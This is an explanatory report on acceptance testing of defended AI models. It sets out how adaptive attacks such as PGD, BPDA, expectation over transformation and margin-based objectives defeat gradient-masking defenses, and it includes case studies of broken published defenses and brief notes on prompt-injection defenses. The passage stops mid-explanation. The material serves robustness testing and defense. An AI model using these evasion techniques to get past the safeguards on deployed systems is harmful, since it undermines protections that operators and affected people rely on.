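# Adaptive Attacks and Gradient Masking in the Acceptance Testing of Defended AI Models

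## Defended models, fixed attacks and acceptance tests

A defended model is a machine-learning model with added protection against inputs designed to fool it. The protection may be special training, a filter in front of the model, or a second program that checks for suspicious inputs. A military buyer runs an acceptance test before taking delivery, and the test should show whether the protection works. Many defenses withstand a standard set of attacks but fail against an adaptive attack, which someone designs for that particular defense using knowledge of how it works. A common reason is gradient masking, in which the defense hides the signal that standard attacks follow without removing the model's weaknesses.

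### The attacker's problem

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong output. In an image, the change can be too small for a person to notice. Spam filters were early targets, in 2004, according to the taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025). In 2013, two research groups independently found an effective way to produce adversarial examples for neural networks.

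Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give the usual formal definition of an adversarial example in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. An altered input qualifies if the model misclassifies it and its distance from the original is at most a small limit, ε (epsilon). For images, the most common distance is the largest change to any single pixel. If pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, ε = 0.03 lets the attacker lighten or darken every pixel by up to 3 percent of the full range. Real adversaries have no reason to respect such a limit. Carlini and colleagues call this way of describing the threat highly limited but still a useful exercise, because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

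The attacker's problem is then one of maximization. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it, with slightly simpler notation:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; L(f(x+\delta),\, y)$$

Here *f* is the model, *x* is the original image, *y* is its correct label and δ is the change to the image. No entry of δ may exceed ε. *L* is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. With the most common loss, a model that gives the correct label a probability of 99 percent has a loss of about 0.01, and one that gives it 1 percent has a loss of about 4.6. The attacker wants the model to output a wrong label and uses high loss as a proxy for that.

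Most attacks decide how to change the input by following the gradient, which is the direction in which a small change most increases the loss. For an image, the gradient is a list with one number per pixel, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. Training uses the same calculation to adjust the model's weights, and an attack carries it one stage further back, to the input. Computing the gradient this way requires access to the weights.

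### Projected gradient descent

The simplest attack is the single-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. This is quick, but the best direction at the original image may be a poor one after the pixels have moved that far.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps and checks the direction again at each. It has become the standard attack on image classifiers. (The name comes from the mathematics of minimizing; the attacker is climbing.) It works as follows:

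1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the limit.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move each pixel by a small step α, up or down according to the sign of its entry in the gradient.
4. If any pixel is now further than ε from its original value, pull it back to the limit. This is the "projection". Pull back any value below 0 or above 1 as well.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then see whether the model's answer is wrong.

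As a formula, with Π for the projection, one round is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(f(x^{t}), y)\right)$$

For example, if a pixel starts at 0.50, with ε = 0.03 and α = 0.01, and the gradient keeps pointing towards brighter values, the pixel goes to 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53. The next step would take it to 0.54, but the projection returns it to 0.53. Testers often repeat the procedure from several random starting points in case one run gets stuck.

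A small classroom experiment by Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, shows how much the extra steps matter. Their network read handwritten digits with 98.63 percent accuracy. With ε at 0.15 for both attacks on the same network, the one-step attack lowered accuracy to 60.20 percent, while PGD, with 20 steps of 0.01, lowered it to 32.47 percent. A tester who used only the one-step attack would have reported nearly twice the accuracy that remained under PGD.

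PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst case. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they conceded that isolated points of much higher loss could exist. Their evidence came from networks trained normally or against PGD itself, so a network with some other defense may behave quite differently.

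### Scoring an attack

Testers report two figures. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack has made the most damaging changes it can find within its limit. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attack achieves its stated goal.

Suppose a test uses 100 images, and the model classifies 95 of them correctly before the attack. The attack then turns 38 of those 95 into errors. That leaves 57 correct, so robust accuracy is 57 percent. The attack success rate is 38 out of 95, or 40 percent. In some papers, the success rate also includes the five images the model got wrong before the attack, which makes it 43 out of 100, or 43 percent. The success rate also depends on the attacker's goal. If the attacker needed a specific error, such as a tank classified as an ambulance, and only 9 of the 38 errors qualified, the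 success rate for that goal is a little over 9 percent, although the model is no safer than before.

If a second attack fools 30 of the 95 images, including 12 that the first attack missed, the two attacks together fool 50 images and robust accuracy drops to 45 percent. The second attack lowers robust accuracy even though it fools fewer images than the first. Carlini and colleagues recommend combining results image by image because an adversary needs only one attack to work on any given image.

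Language models seldom have a natural ε, since an attacker can usually write any text. Evaluations of these models mostly report the attack success rate.

### Defenses, and what the attacker knows of them

The main families of defense are:

- special training, in which the maker shows the model adversarial examples with their correct labels (adversarial training);
- input cleaning, which smooths, compresses or rounds off an input before the model receives it;
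- detection, in which a separate check flags suspicious inputs and rejects them;
- randomization, which adds noise or switches between models so that an attacker cannot predict the exact computation;
- patch removal, which finds and blanks out the conspicuous printed patterns that an adversary can place on or near an object;
- guardrails on language models, meaning the filters, instructions and extra training that keep a model from obeying harmful or smuggled requests.

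A fixed attack is a procedure, or a stored set of attack inputs, that the tester chooses without regard to the defense under test. Hummel and colleagues, for example, added an input-cleaning step that rounded every pixel to one of 16 shades of gray, and accuracy at ε = 0.15 rose from 32.47 to 46.56 percent. But they tested it only on attack images they had already made against the network without the rounding. An adversary who attacked the network with the rounding in place could still use those stored images, so accuracy under such an attack would be at most 46.56 percent and might be well below that. The three researchers presented this only as an illustration.

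Adaptive attacks can succeed far more often than fixed ones. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) examines defenses against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model reads while doing a job for somebody else. Ready-made templates from a public benchmark had low success rates against several defenses, but attacks that took the defense into account succeeded up to 50.0 percent of the time. Carlini and colleagues call tests that use only fixed attacks "of very limited utility". That is a little harsh, because fixed attacks are repeatable, take few resources to run and weed out the worst defenses early. However, passing them is only weak evidence that a defense works.

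Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model and its defense, including the weights, and can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs. NIST uses "gray-box" for everything in between, such as when the attacker knows the model's design but not its weights.

Black-box attackers can work without access to the model's gradient in several ways. If the model returns confidence scores, they can estimate the gradient by making small changes to the input and measuring how the scores change. If it returns only a label, they can search along the boundary where the label changes. They can also build a substitute model, attack it with full knowledge of how it works, and try the resulting inputs on the real target, which often works. According to NIST, recent methods typically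 need fewer than 1,000 queries.

White-box testing follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which is to assume that the adversary knows how the system works and to keep secret only something small and replaceable, like a key. This can look unfair to the vendor, since an enemy may never obtain a military system's weights, but designs leak and enemies capture equipment. A model that truly withstands white-box attacks also withstands black-box ones, though the reverse does not follow.

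### What an acceptance test decides

In US government purchasing, acceptance is a legal act. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for federal contracts, defines it in *46.101 Definitions* as the act by which an authorized representative of the government takes ownership of supplies or approves services. Under *46.501 General*, the government acknowledges by accepting goods that they meet the contract's quality and quantity requirements, and it ordinarily finishes its own quality checks first. It can also conditionally accept a product that falls short, in which case the contractor must correct it by a set date.

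An acceptance test helps a buyer decide whether to accept a model. The buyer judges the model against the contract, so if the contract doesn't mention adaptive attacks, the buyer has weak grounds for refusing a model because an adaptive attack succeeds against it.

The closest official guide to the order of testing is *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), a manual on testing systems against cyberattack from the Department of War (the name the Department of Defense has used since 2025). The contractor tests first, during development. The government then runs acceptance testing on what the contractor delivers, which may be a first release or a later update. The test team recommends either accepting the product or returning it for repair, and the program manager decides. Further government developmental testing follows, while the design can still change, and then operational testing.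 Acceptance testing may include parts of these two later stages.

The vendor's own tests differ from the acceptance test mainly in who runs them. The developers know the defense best, so they could mount the best attack on it, but they have also spent months trying to make it work. Carlini and colleagues observe that developers in this position easily take the failure of standard attacks as proof of success, when they should start trying to break the defense themselves.

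Operational testing comes late in the process and has a different purpose. Federal law, in the text on GovInfo, defines it as a field test under realistic combat conditions to determine whether equipment is effective and suitable for typical military users. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) governs this stage for systems that contain AI. A field exercise can reveal that soldiers misread a display or that dust interferes with a camera. It is a poor setting for spending weeks computing attacks against one filter, and by then the government may already own the product.

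### What a failed attack shows

No tester can try every permitted change. A digit image of the kind Hummel and colleagues used has 784 pixels, and even if each pixel could only be raised or lowered by the full ε, there would be 2<sup>784</sup> combinations, a number with 237 digits. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists the sensitivity of models to small input changes among the reasons comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. For particular inputs and small limits, a mathematical proof can sometimes establish whether any permitted change makes the model err. Otherwise the tester has to search for such a change, and if the search finds nothing, either none exists or the attack missed it.

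The second explanation is common. Carlini and colleagues warn that attacks very often fail only because of a correctable error in how they are applied. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) measured the extent of the problem by running a standard package of four attacks, which needs no tuning, on more than 50 models from 35 published papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models it fell by more than 10 percent. The package, which they proposed as a minimum test for any new defense, was itself a fixed attack, so attacks built for each model might have lowered the figures further.

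*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which tested language model defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, likewise concludes that the most an evaluation can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken". Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true figure for the test images, and a weaker attack can only raise the measured value. If the invented test of 100 images had returned 90 percent instead of 57, the buyer could not have told from the score alone whether the model was much better or the attack much worse.

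## How gradient masking makes an attack fail without making the model safer

Under gradient masking, the gradient may be zero, too noisy to follow, or pointing in the wrong direction, according to *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018). An attack such as PGD then stalls or wanders, and the tester records a high robust accuracy even though some altered images within the perturbation limit would fool the model. The developer may not have intended this and often does not know about it.

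### Defensive distillation

The best-known early case is defensive distillation, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed. One of the group worked at the US Army Research Laboratory. The defense changes the last step of a classifier, in which a function called softmax turns the network's raw scores *z*, one per class, into probabilities:

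$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

*T* is the "temperature", normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. The developer proceeds as follows:

1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Record the probabilities it gives for each training image, for example 80 percent "seven" and 20 percent "one".
3. Train a second network of the same size on those probabilities, at the same temperature.
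4. Put the second network into use at temperature 1.

Papernot and colleagues expected this to smooth the model, so that small changes to an image would matter less. The success rate of their attack fell from 95.89 to 0.45 percent on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and from 87.89 to 5.11 percent on small color photographs (CIFAR-10). Gradients shrank by a factor of up to 10<sup>30</sup>, and the researchers believed this was why the model was safer.

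Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, traced the small gradients to the large scores that a distilled network produces. During training, the softmax divides every score by 100, so the network learns to produce scores about 100 times larger. After training, the division is removed but the scores stay large. The absolute values of an image's scores added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one.

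A toy model shows why large scores stop an attack. It has a single input *x* and two classes, and its margin, meaning the correct class's score minus the wrong class's, is

$$m(x) = 10\,(x - 0.3)$$

The answer is correct while the margin is positive. At *x* = 0.5 the margin is 2, and lowering *x* by 0.25 brings the margin to −0.5 and flips the answer. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is ln(1 + e<sup>−m</sup>) here, and its gradient is

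$$\frac{dL}{dx} = -\frac{m'(x)}{1+e^{m(x)}}$$

The fraction 1/(1 + e<sup>m</sup>) is the probability of the wrong class. At *x* = 0.5 it is about 0.12, which makes the gradient about −1.2. The gradient is negative, so the attacker raises the loss by lowering *x*. With ε = 0.25 and steps of 0.05, PGD reaches *x* = 0.25 in five steps and succeeds.

Multiplying both scores by 100 leaves every prediction the same, because the larger score is still the larger one. But the margin at *x* = 0.5 is now 200, and the wrong class has a probability of about e<sup>−200</sup>, or roughly 10<sup>−87</sup>. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 10<sup>−45</sup>, so the computer rounds this probability to zero. The gradient is then exactly zero, PGD starting from 0.5 does not move, and the test reports full robustness, even though the shift of 0.25 still flips the answer.

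Attacking the margin instead of the loss succeeds. The margin's slope is 1,000 everywhere, so the attacker always knows which direction to move and reaches 0.25 in the same five steps. Dividing the scores by 100 before computing the loss also works. A random starting point would let PGD succeed some of the time in this example, but only because there is a single input. In an image with thousands of pixels, random changes mostly cancel out, so the margin barely changes.

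Carlini and Wagner modified an existing attack with the division and two other small changes. The modified attack made the distilled digit classifier output a chosen wrong digit for 96.4 percent of images, altering 4.7 percent of the pixels on average. It succeeded 86 percent of the time on an ordinary network, but they concede that the comparison is a little unfair because they had tuned the attack to distilled networks.

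In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), the same two researchers attacked the difference between raw scores and succeeded every time. In the original experiments on digits, raising the temperature from 1 to 100 had cut the older attack's success rate from 91 to 0.5 percent. When the two researchers varied the temperature with their new attack, it had no visible effect on how much an image had to change to fool the model (the correlation was −0.05). This is strong evidence of masking, because the setting that was supposed to control the model's robustness affected only the older attack. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), which proposes a revised version, acknowledges that attackers can evade the original.

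### Masking that a model learns

The term "gradient masking" comes from *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot et al., 2016), where it describes defenses that produce a model without useful gradients. Papernot et al. tested distillation as one example. The one-step attack, FGSM, failed when they computed it on the distilled network. They then trained a substitute network on the distilled network's answers and computed the attack on that instead, which succeeded against the distilled network at every distillation temperature they tried. The substitute was not distilled, so it still had the gradients the attack needed.

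In these cases the developer's changes to the model had damaged the gradient. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that a model can also learn to damage its own gradient during training. In adversarial training, the developer repeatedly attacks the current model and adjusts its weights to lower the loss on the resulting images. If the attack takes only one step, the training loss can become equally low in two ways. The model can become hard to fool, or its loss can become so sharply curved around each training image that a single gradient step goes in a poor direction.

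Tramèr and colleagues' main example was a large image classifier that Kurakin and others had earlier trained against a one-step attack, with ε up to 16/256. It misclassified 22.0 percent of unaltered images and 26.6 percent of images under that attack, while an undefended copy misclassified 69.6 percent of the attacked images. The defense therefore seemed to remove nearly all of the attack's effect. But when Tramèr and colleagues added a random step of half the permitted size before the single gradient step, the defended model's error rose to 64.8 percent.

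This model's gradients were larger on average than those of the undefended copy, but they pointed the wrong way. A random step followed by a gradient step did more damage than two gradient steps, which produced an error of 58.3 percent. Training against the improved attack did not solve the problem either. A digit classifier trained that way was more than 90 percent accurate under the new attack but 18.0 percent under PGD with 20 steps.

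### Shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding gradients

The fullest study of masking is *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018). It distinguishes three kinds of "obfuscated gradients", its term for masking that results from how a defense is built rather than masking that a model learns.

Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, either because an operation such as rounding has no usable slope or because of a numerical fault. The distilled network's zero gradients fit best under numerical faults. Thermometer encoding is an example of an operation with no usable slope. It replaces each pixel value with a row of digits that fills with 1s from the left as the value rises. With ten digits, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the pixel to 0.69 changes nothing, and just past 0.7 the seventh digit jumps to 1. The slope is therefore zero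 everywhere except at the jumps, where it is undefined.

Stochastic gradients come from randomness in the defense. One defense resizes each image to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels across and then pads it at random to 331. An attacker who computes the gradient for one random draw gets a direction that suits that draw but may not suit the next. The attacker can fix this by averaging the gradient over many draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT).

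Vanishing or exploding gradients arise in very long computations. The gradient of a chain of operations is a product with one factor for each operation. Over 100 operations, the gradient shrinks to about 10<sup>−30</sup> of its original size if every factor is 0.5, and grows by a factor of about 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> if every factor is 1.5. PixelDefend, a defense that uses a generative model to rebuild the image before classifying it, makes gradients vanish. Its developers dismissed an attack on the whole system because of this and the amount of computation required.

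### Getting a gradient through a filter

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) is Athalye and colleagues' method for shattered gradients, and they also used it on PixelDefend. Suppose a filter *g* cleans the image before it reaches the classifier, and write ℓ(*u*) for the classifier's loss on an image *u*. The attacker wants to raise ℓ(*g*(*x*)). By the chain rule, the gradient is

$$\nabla_x\, \ell(g(x)) = J_g(x)^{\top}\, \nabla_u \ell(u)\big|_{u=g(x)}$$

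Here *J<sub>g</sub>* is the table of slopes showing how much each filtered pixel changes when each input pixel changes. If the filter rounds, these slopes are zero almost everywhere, so the whole product is too, even though the classifier's own gradient is usable.

However, a cleaning filter is only useful if the cleaned image looks like the original, so *g*(*x*) ≈ *x*. The function that returns its input unchanged has a slope of 1 for each pixel with respect to itself and 0 for the rest. Putting those slopes in place of *J<sub>g</sub>* gives

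$$\nabla_x\, \ell(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u \ell(u)\big|_{u=g(x)}$$

The attacker runs the image through the real filter and the classifier, computes the classifier's gradient at the filtered image, and uses that gradient to alter the unfiltered image as if the filter were absent.

The filter in the student experiment by Hummel and colleagues rounds each pixel to one of 16 shades of gray. Any input between 0.500 and 0.567 becomes 8/15, or about 0.533, so for a pixel at 0.52, ordinary PGD computes a slope of zero and leaves it unchanged. With BPDA, if the classifier's gradient at the filtered image points toward a brighter pixel, the attacker raises the input from 0.52 to 0.53, then 0.54, and so on. The filtered pixel stays the same for four steps, then jumps to 0.6 when the fifth step brings the input to 0.57. The small steps add up in the unfiltered image until they cross a rounding boundary,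 and the filter then enlarges the change.

The same method works on any part of a model that has no usable gradient, as long as the attacker can find a smooth stand-in that behaves similarly. For thermometer encoding, the stand-in replaces each sudden jump with a ramp. The attacker uses it only to compute the gradient and keeps the real component when running the model forward. Using the stand-in for the forward run too made the attack many times weaker against thermometer encoding and ineffective against PixelDefend. The approximate gradient is slightly wrong at each step, but over many steps it is usually good enough.

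### The ICLR 2018 defenses

Athalye and colleagues tried these methods on defenses from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. In a talk on the work, they explained that nine of the 13 defense papers there reported robustness to white-box attacks without a mathematical proof. They attacked all nine defenses under the conditions stated in each paper, including its limit on how much an attack could change the input.

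| Defense | Data | Obfuscated gradients | Accuracy or result claimed | Accuracy after the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations (such as compression and rebuilding from patches) | ImageNet | Shattered, some also stochastic | Over 60% | 0% |
| Detector based on distances to neighboring examples | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | Developers' own adaptive attack never succeeded | 5% |
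| Random removal of neurons | CIFAR-10 | Stochastic | – | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | Stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | Vanishing or exploding | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | Vanishing or exploding | Over 95% for the strongest version | 55% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | CIFAR-10 | None | – | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | None | 16% | 15% |

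*The figures come from Athalye and colleagues, who repeat no claimed accuracy for the two defenses marked with a dash. Limits on the change differ between defenses, so the rows do not rank them.*

Seven of the nine defenses relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of them completely and Defense-GAN partly. Defense-GAN replaces each input with the closest image that a generative model can produce. Athalye and colleagues found that the generative model could produce adversarial examples, so a perfect version of the defense would have let them all through. The real version searches for the closest image imperfectly and tends to move away from these examples, so the theoretically best attack fails. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded 45 percent of the time. The defense's remaining robustness seems to have come from its imperfect search.

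The developers had tested their defenses at length. The attackers estimated that about half of a typical paper was evaluation, but the attacks in it were too weak. The tests of random neuron removal used a single gradient step and a single random draw. The developers of random resizing considered an attack over many more random choices but called it "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried it out by sampling from those choices.

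Thermometer encoding also came in a version with adversarial training, for which its developers reported 80 percent accuracy under attack. The new attack cut this to 30 percent. Adversarial training alone gave about 50 percent at the same perturbation limit, so adding the encoding had made the model less robust. The encoding had weakened the attack used in training, so the model was never trained against a strong one.

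The study can fairly be criticized because it covers one year of one conference, and because the attackers mostly broke components one at a time and did not usually test them in combination with adversarial training. But they reproduced each paper's original result with its original attack before trying their own, showed their findings to the developers and published their code, so the drops are hard to blame on a faulty copy of the defense.

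Both surviving defenses were forms of adversarial training. They changed the model's weights and put nothing in front of the model that would break the gradient. Their developers had also tested them with strong iterative attacks and reported correspondingly modest results. PGD training worked much better than cascade training. At ε = 0.015, the smaller limit used for cascade training, PGD training gave more than 70 percent accuracy, while cascade training gave 15 or 16 percent. However, PGD training was difficult to apply to large image collections and protected much less well against changes measured in a different way.

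### Later cases

Gradient masking persisted after 2018. One example is diffusion purification, which adds noise to an image and then uses a diffusion model, the kind of system behind many image generators, to remove both the noise and any adversarial change. The long chain of denoising steps makes the gradient vanish or explode, each run is random, and computing the full gradient takes a lot of memory. According to *DiffAttack* (2023), the standard attack package from Croce and Hein fails against diffusion purification for these reasons.

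Many developers of diffusion-based purification defenses treated BPDA as the strongest available attack because it avoids the full gradient. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) questions that practice, and later results support the criticism. The developers of DiffPure, a leading example of these defenses, reported 71.29 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The best evaluation practice of 2023 lowered this to 51.13 percent. *ADBM* (2024) then used PGD with the complete gradient, many random draws and many steps, and lowered it to 45.83 percent. BPDA works around a missing gradient, but when the true gradient can be computed, using it can give a stronger attack, even though it takes more computation.

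Ordinary training choices can also mask gradients. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) traces one case to label smoothing, a common technique that trains a model to be slightly less than fully confident in the correct answer. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, reports that certain settings of TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, cause masking and inflate the model's measured robustness. So a vendor's statement that a model was adversarially trained does not rule out masking.

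Compression is another source of gradient masking, and it matters for equipment in the field. Developers often round a model's numbers to low precision so that it will run on a small device, and the rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) warns that such a model looks resistant to gradient attacks, but an attacker can compute the attack on a full-precision copy and transfer it. Transferred attacks often work better against the compressed model than against an uncompressed one.

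A tester who knows how a defense works may still not get past the masking. *Localize and Neutralize* (2026) describes a defense that counters instructions hidden in images by finding the most suspicious parts of an image and blanking them out. Its developers built an attack that included a smooth version of the blanking step in every gradient calculation, but the optimization was unstable and the attack failed. Other adaptive strategies succeeded more often than the non-adaptive attack. A tester who had tried only the first attack would have overestimated how well the defense resists adaptive attacks.

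Some new defenses deliberately mislead the attacker about which direction to search. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) proposes shifting the direction that a black-box attacker estimates from the model's confidence scores. The defense held up better than two others under two adaptive attacks. It may be useful against an attacker who can only query the model, but misdirecting the search does not remove the inputs that fool the model.

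A recent example comes from model inversion, a privacy attack in which an attacker with full access to a trained model tries to reconstruct recognizable images of the people in its training data. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, noticed that developers mostly tested defenses with one standard attack at its published settings, even when the defense altered the gradients that attack relies on. They made two simple changes to the attack, replacing its loss and multiplying its step size by ten, and ran it on 13 kinds of model, both defended and undefended.

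One of the defenses, NegLS, works by making the model overconfident, much as distillation did. On a set of celebrity faces, a separate classifier matched the standard attack's images to the right person 10.5 percent of the time, compared with 69.2 percent for the adapted attack's images. For another defense, Trap-MID, the rate rose from 40.1 to 87.3 percent. With one of the two main model designs, the adapted attacks did better than the standard ones in 25 of 26 combinations of model and dataset.

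The replacement loss that worked best against NegLS keeps its gradient when the model is fully confident. With ordinary cross-entropy, the slope with respect to the target person's score is *p* − 1, which approaches 0 as the probability *p* approaches 1. Smith and colleagues altered the loss so that the slope settles near −0.05, which lets the attack keep improving the image.

The adapted attack also did better than the standard attack against a model with no defense, with a success rate of 96.9 percent compared with 82.3 percent. The defenses therefore still had some effect. NegLS appeared to cut leakage to about an eighth of the undefended level under the standard attack, and to about seven-tenths under the adapted attack. The gap between the attacks depended on the data. On a second set of faces, the adapted attack raised the success rate against NegLS only from 34.0 to 35.9 percent.

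NegLS looked for adaptive attacks by trying a higher step size and the cross-entropy loss, but only separately.

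## How an attack is built for a particular defense

A tester has to work out whether a particular defense calls for BPDA, averaging over random draws, attacking raw scores, or some combination of these. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen published defenses and described the whole process, including their wrong guesses. Earlier studies had usually shown only the final, successful attack. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the necessary tools already existed but that the defenses' developers had trouble applying them.

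### The steps

The process runs roughly as follows:

1. Read the paper and the code, and state what the defense relies on. The code often helps more, because it determines what the model actually computes.
2. Guess where the defense could fail. A filter may break the gradient, for instance, and a model trained with an unusual loss may be a poor match for attacks that use the usual one.
3. Choose an objective, meaning the quantity that the attack tries to raise or lower, so that progress on it really brings the attack closer to success.
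4. Drop any component or term that the attack can do without.
5. Optimize, starting with plain gradient steps.
6. If the attack fails, find out why, for example by plotting the loss around a few images.
7. Revise the guess or the objective, and try again.

The resulting attacks were consistently simpler than the developers' own. When a simple attack fails, the tester has few possible causes to check.

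For one of the thirteen defenses, the attack needed hardly any revision. The defense compressed each image before classifying it, to stop attacks that change a few pixels by any amount. Its developers made adversarial examples for the unprotected classifier and showed that compression undid them. Tramèr and colleagues could include the compression directly in the gradient calculation because every operation in it already had a usable slope. Their attack succeeded by changing a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with about 15 for an undefended model. The developers had reported more than 75 percent accuracy on handwritten digits with up to 55 pixels changed, although changing 25 pixels can be enough to alter which digit a person sees.

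### Choosing the objective

Most attacks raise the cross-entropy loss, which depends only on the probability of the correct class. Suppose a model with ten classes gives the correct class 11 percent for one altered image and splits the rest evenly. Each wrong class gets just under 10 percent, so the model still classifies the image correctly, with a loss of about 2.2. For a second altered image, the model gives the correct class 49 percent and one wrong class 51 percent, so it misclassifies the image with a loss of only 0.71. An attack that kept the image with the higher loss would discard the second image, even though it is the only one misclassified.

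The margin over the best wrong class avoids this problem because it is negative exactly when the answer is wrong. Tramèr and colleagues call an objective consistent if a better value always means a stronger attack. Many of the developers' objectives were not consistent, so an attack could have optimized them perfectly without fooling the model.

Targeting one wrong class at a time often helps. With ten classes, the tester runs nine attacks on each image, one for each wrong class, and counts the defense as having failed on that image if any of them works.

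### Assuming that the attacker knows the design

To tailor an attack to a defense, a tester must know its design, and giving the tester that knowledge follows Kerckhoffs' principle. *Adversarial robustness via stochastic regularization of neural activation sensitivity* (2020) uses another term from cryptography, "security by obscurity", for defenses that fail such attacks.

Besides the risk of leaks and capture, there are three other reasons to give the tester access to the design, even if the real enemy knows less. A buyer can't measure how much an enemy knows and may not notice when that changes. Replacing a leaked defense may mean retraining the model and updating every device that runs it. And a tester has weeks to find a weakness, while an enemy may have years, so access to the design makes up for some of the missing time.

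This makes the test pessimistic for a system that enemies can only observe from outside. To estimate the near-term risk, a buyer can run a second test with less access, but a good result holds only as long as the enemy learns no more about the system than that test assumes.

Athalye and colleagues add that the attack must come after the developer has completely specified the defense. If the developer later changes the defense, the next attack must take the change into account. A report of adaptive attacks on an earlier version is therefore weak evidence about the version the vendor delivers.

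### What happened to the thirteen defenses

All thirteen defenses did much worse than their developers had reported. On CIFAR-10, eight had an accuracy of 5 percent or less. Two others, one for digit images and one for speech recognition, could be fooled by changes about as large as those needed to fool an undefended model. The remaining three kept an accuracy between 11 and 44 percent, depending on the version, which is about the same as or lower than adversarial training alone gives. The developers of twelve of the defenses confirmed the results, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

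Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defenses that leading conferences had accepted and that each illustrated a different idea, so the thirteen are not a random sample. However, they published the results for every defense they had initially selected, so they did not leave out any that held up.

According to the study, nearly all of the developers ran adaptive attacks, up from a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. But its case notes record no adaptive evaluation for four of the defenses and only standard attacks for a fifth. The study is therefore evidence of at most eight failed adaptive evaluations, or nine if the developers of one of the four are right to dispute its description.

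Several faults recur in the developers' tests:

- They reused an attack that had broken an earlier defense without changing it to fit the new one.
- They attacked the model with part of the defense missing, as with the compressed images.
- They stopped too early or took steps that were too small. For one ensemble of models, tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48 to 26 percent.
- They ran several close relatives of PGD, which tend to fail together.
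- They combined too many goals in one objective, as many as four in the case of one detector.
- They failed to average over a random defense's choices at each step.

Some developers also used their weak attack for adversarial training, which backfired as it had with thermometer encoding.

### k-winners-take-all

In most image classifiers, each layer sets its negative outputs to zero and passes on the rest. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, proposed keeping only a layer's *k* largest outputs and setting the rest to zero. In the version that Tramèr and colleagues attacked, *k* was a tenth of the layer's outputs.

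Suppose two outputs, 2.01 and 2.00, compete for the last place. A tiny change to the image can reverse their order, and the next layer then receives a value of about 2 from a different neuron. With many layers, the model's scores jump constantly as the image changes, and the gradient on one side of a jump doesn't show how the scores behave on the other. The three researchers intended this because they wanted adversarial examples to be "evasive rather than eliminated".

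The network's designers tested it with PGD, several other gradient attacks and examples transferred from another network. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.031, its accuracy under attack was 13.1 percent after ordinary training, compared with 0 percent for the usual design. With adversarial training, the figures were 50.7 percent and 43.6 percent. The designers also argued that BPDA would fail because the errors of any smooth approximation it used would build up from layer to layer.

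Tramèr and colleagues began by running PGD for 400 steps instead of 40. The loss swung wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then plotted the model's scores along a random direction and found flat stretches separated by jumps, even for changes of 0.1 percent or less. This suggested ignoring the slope at a single point and measuring the trend over a wider area. The standard way to do so is to add a random change δ to the image, subtract the same change, and compare the losses:

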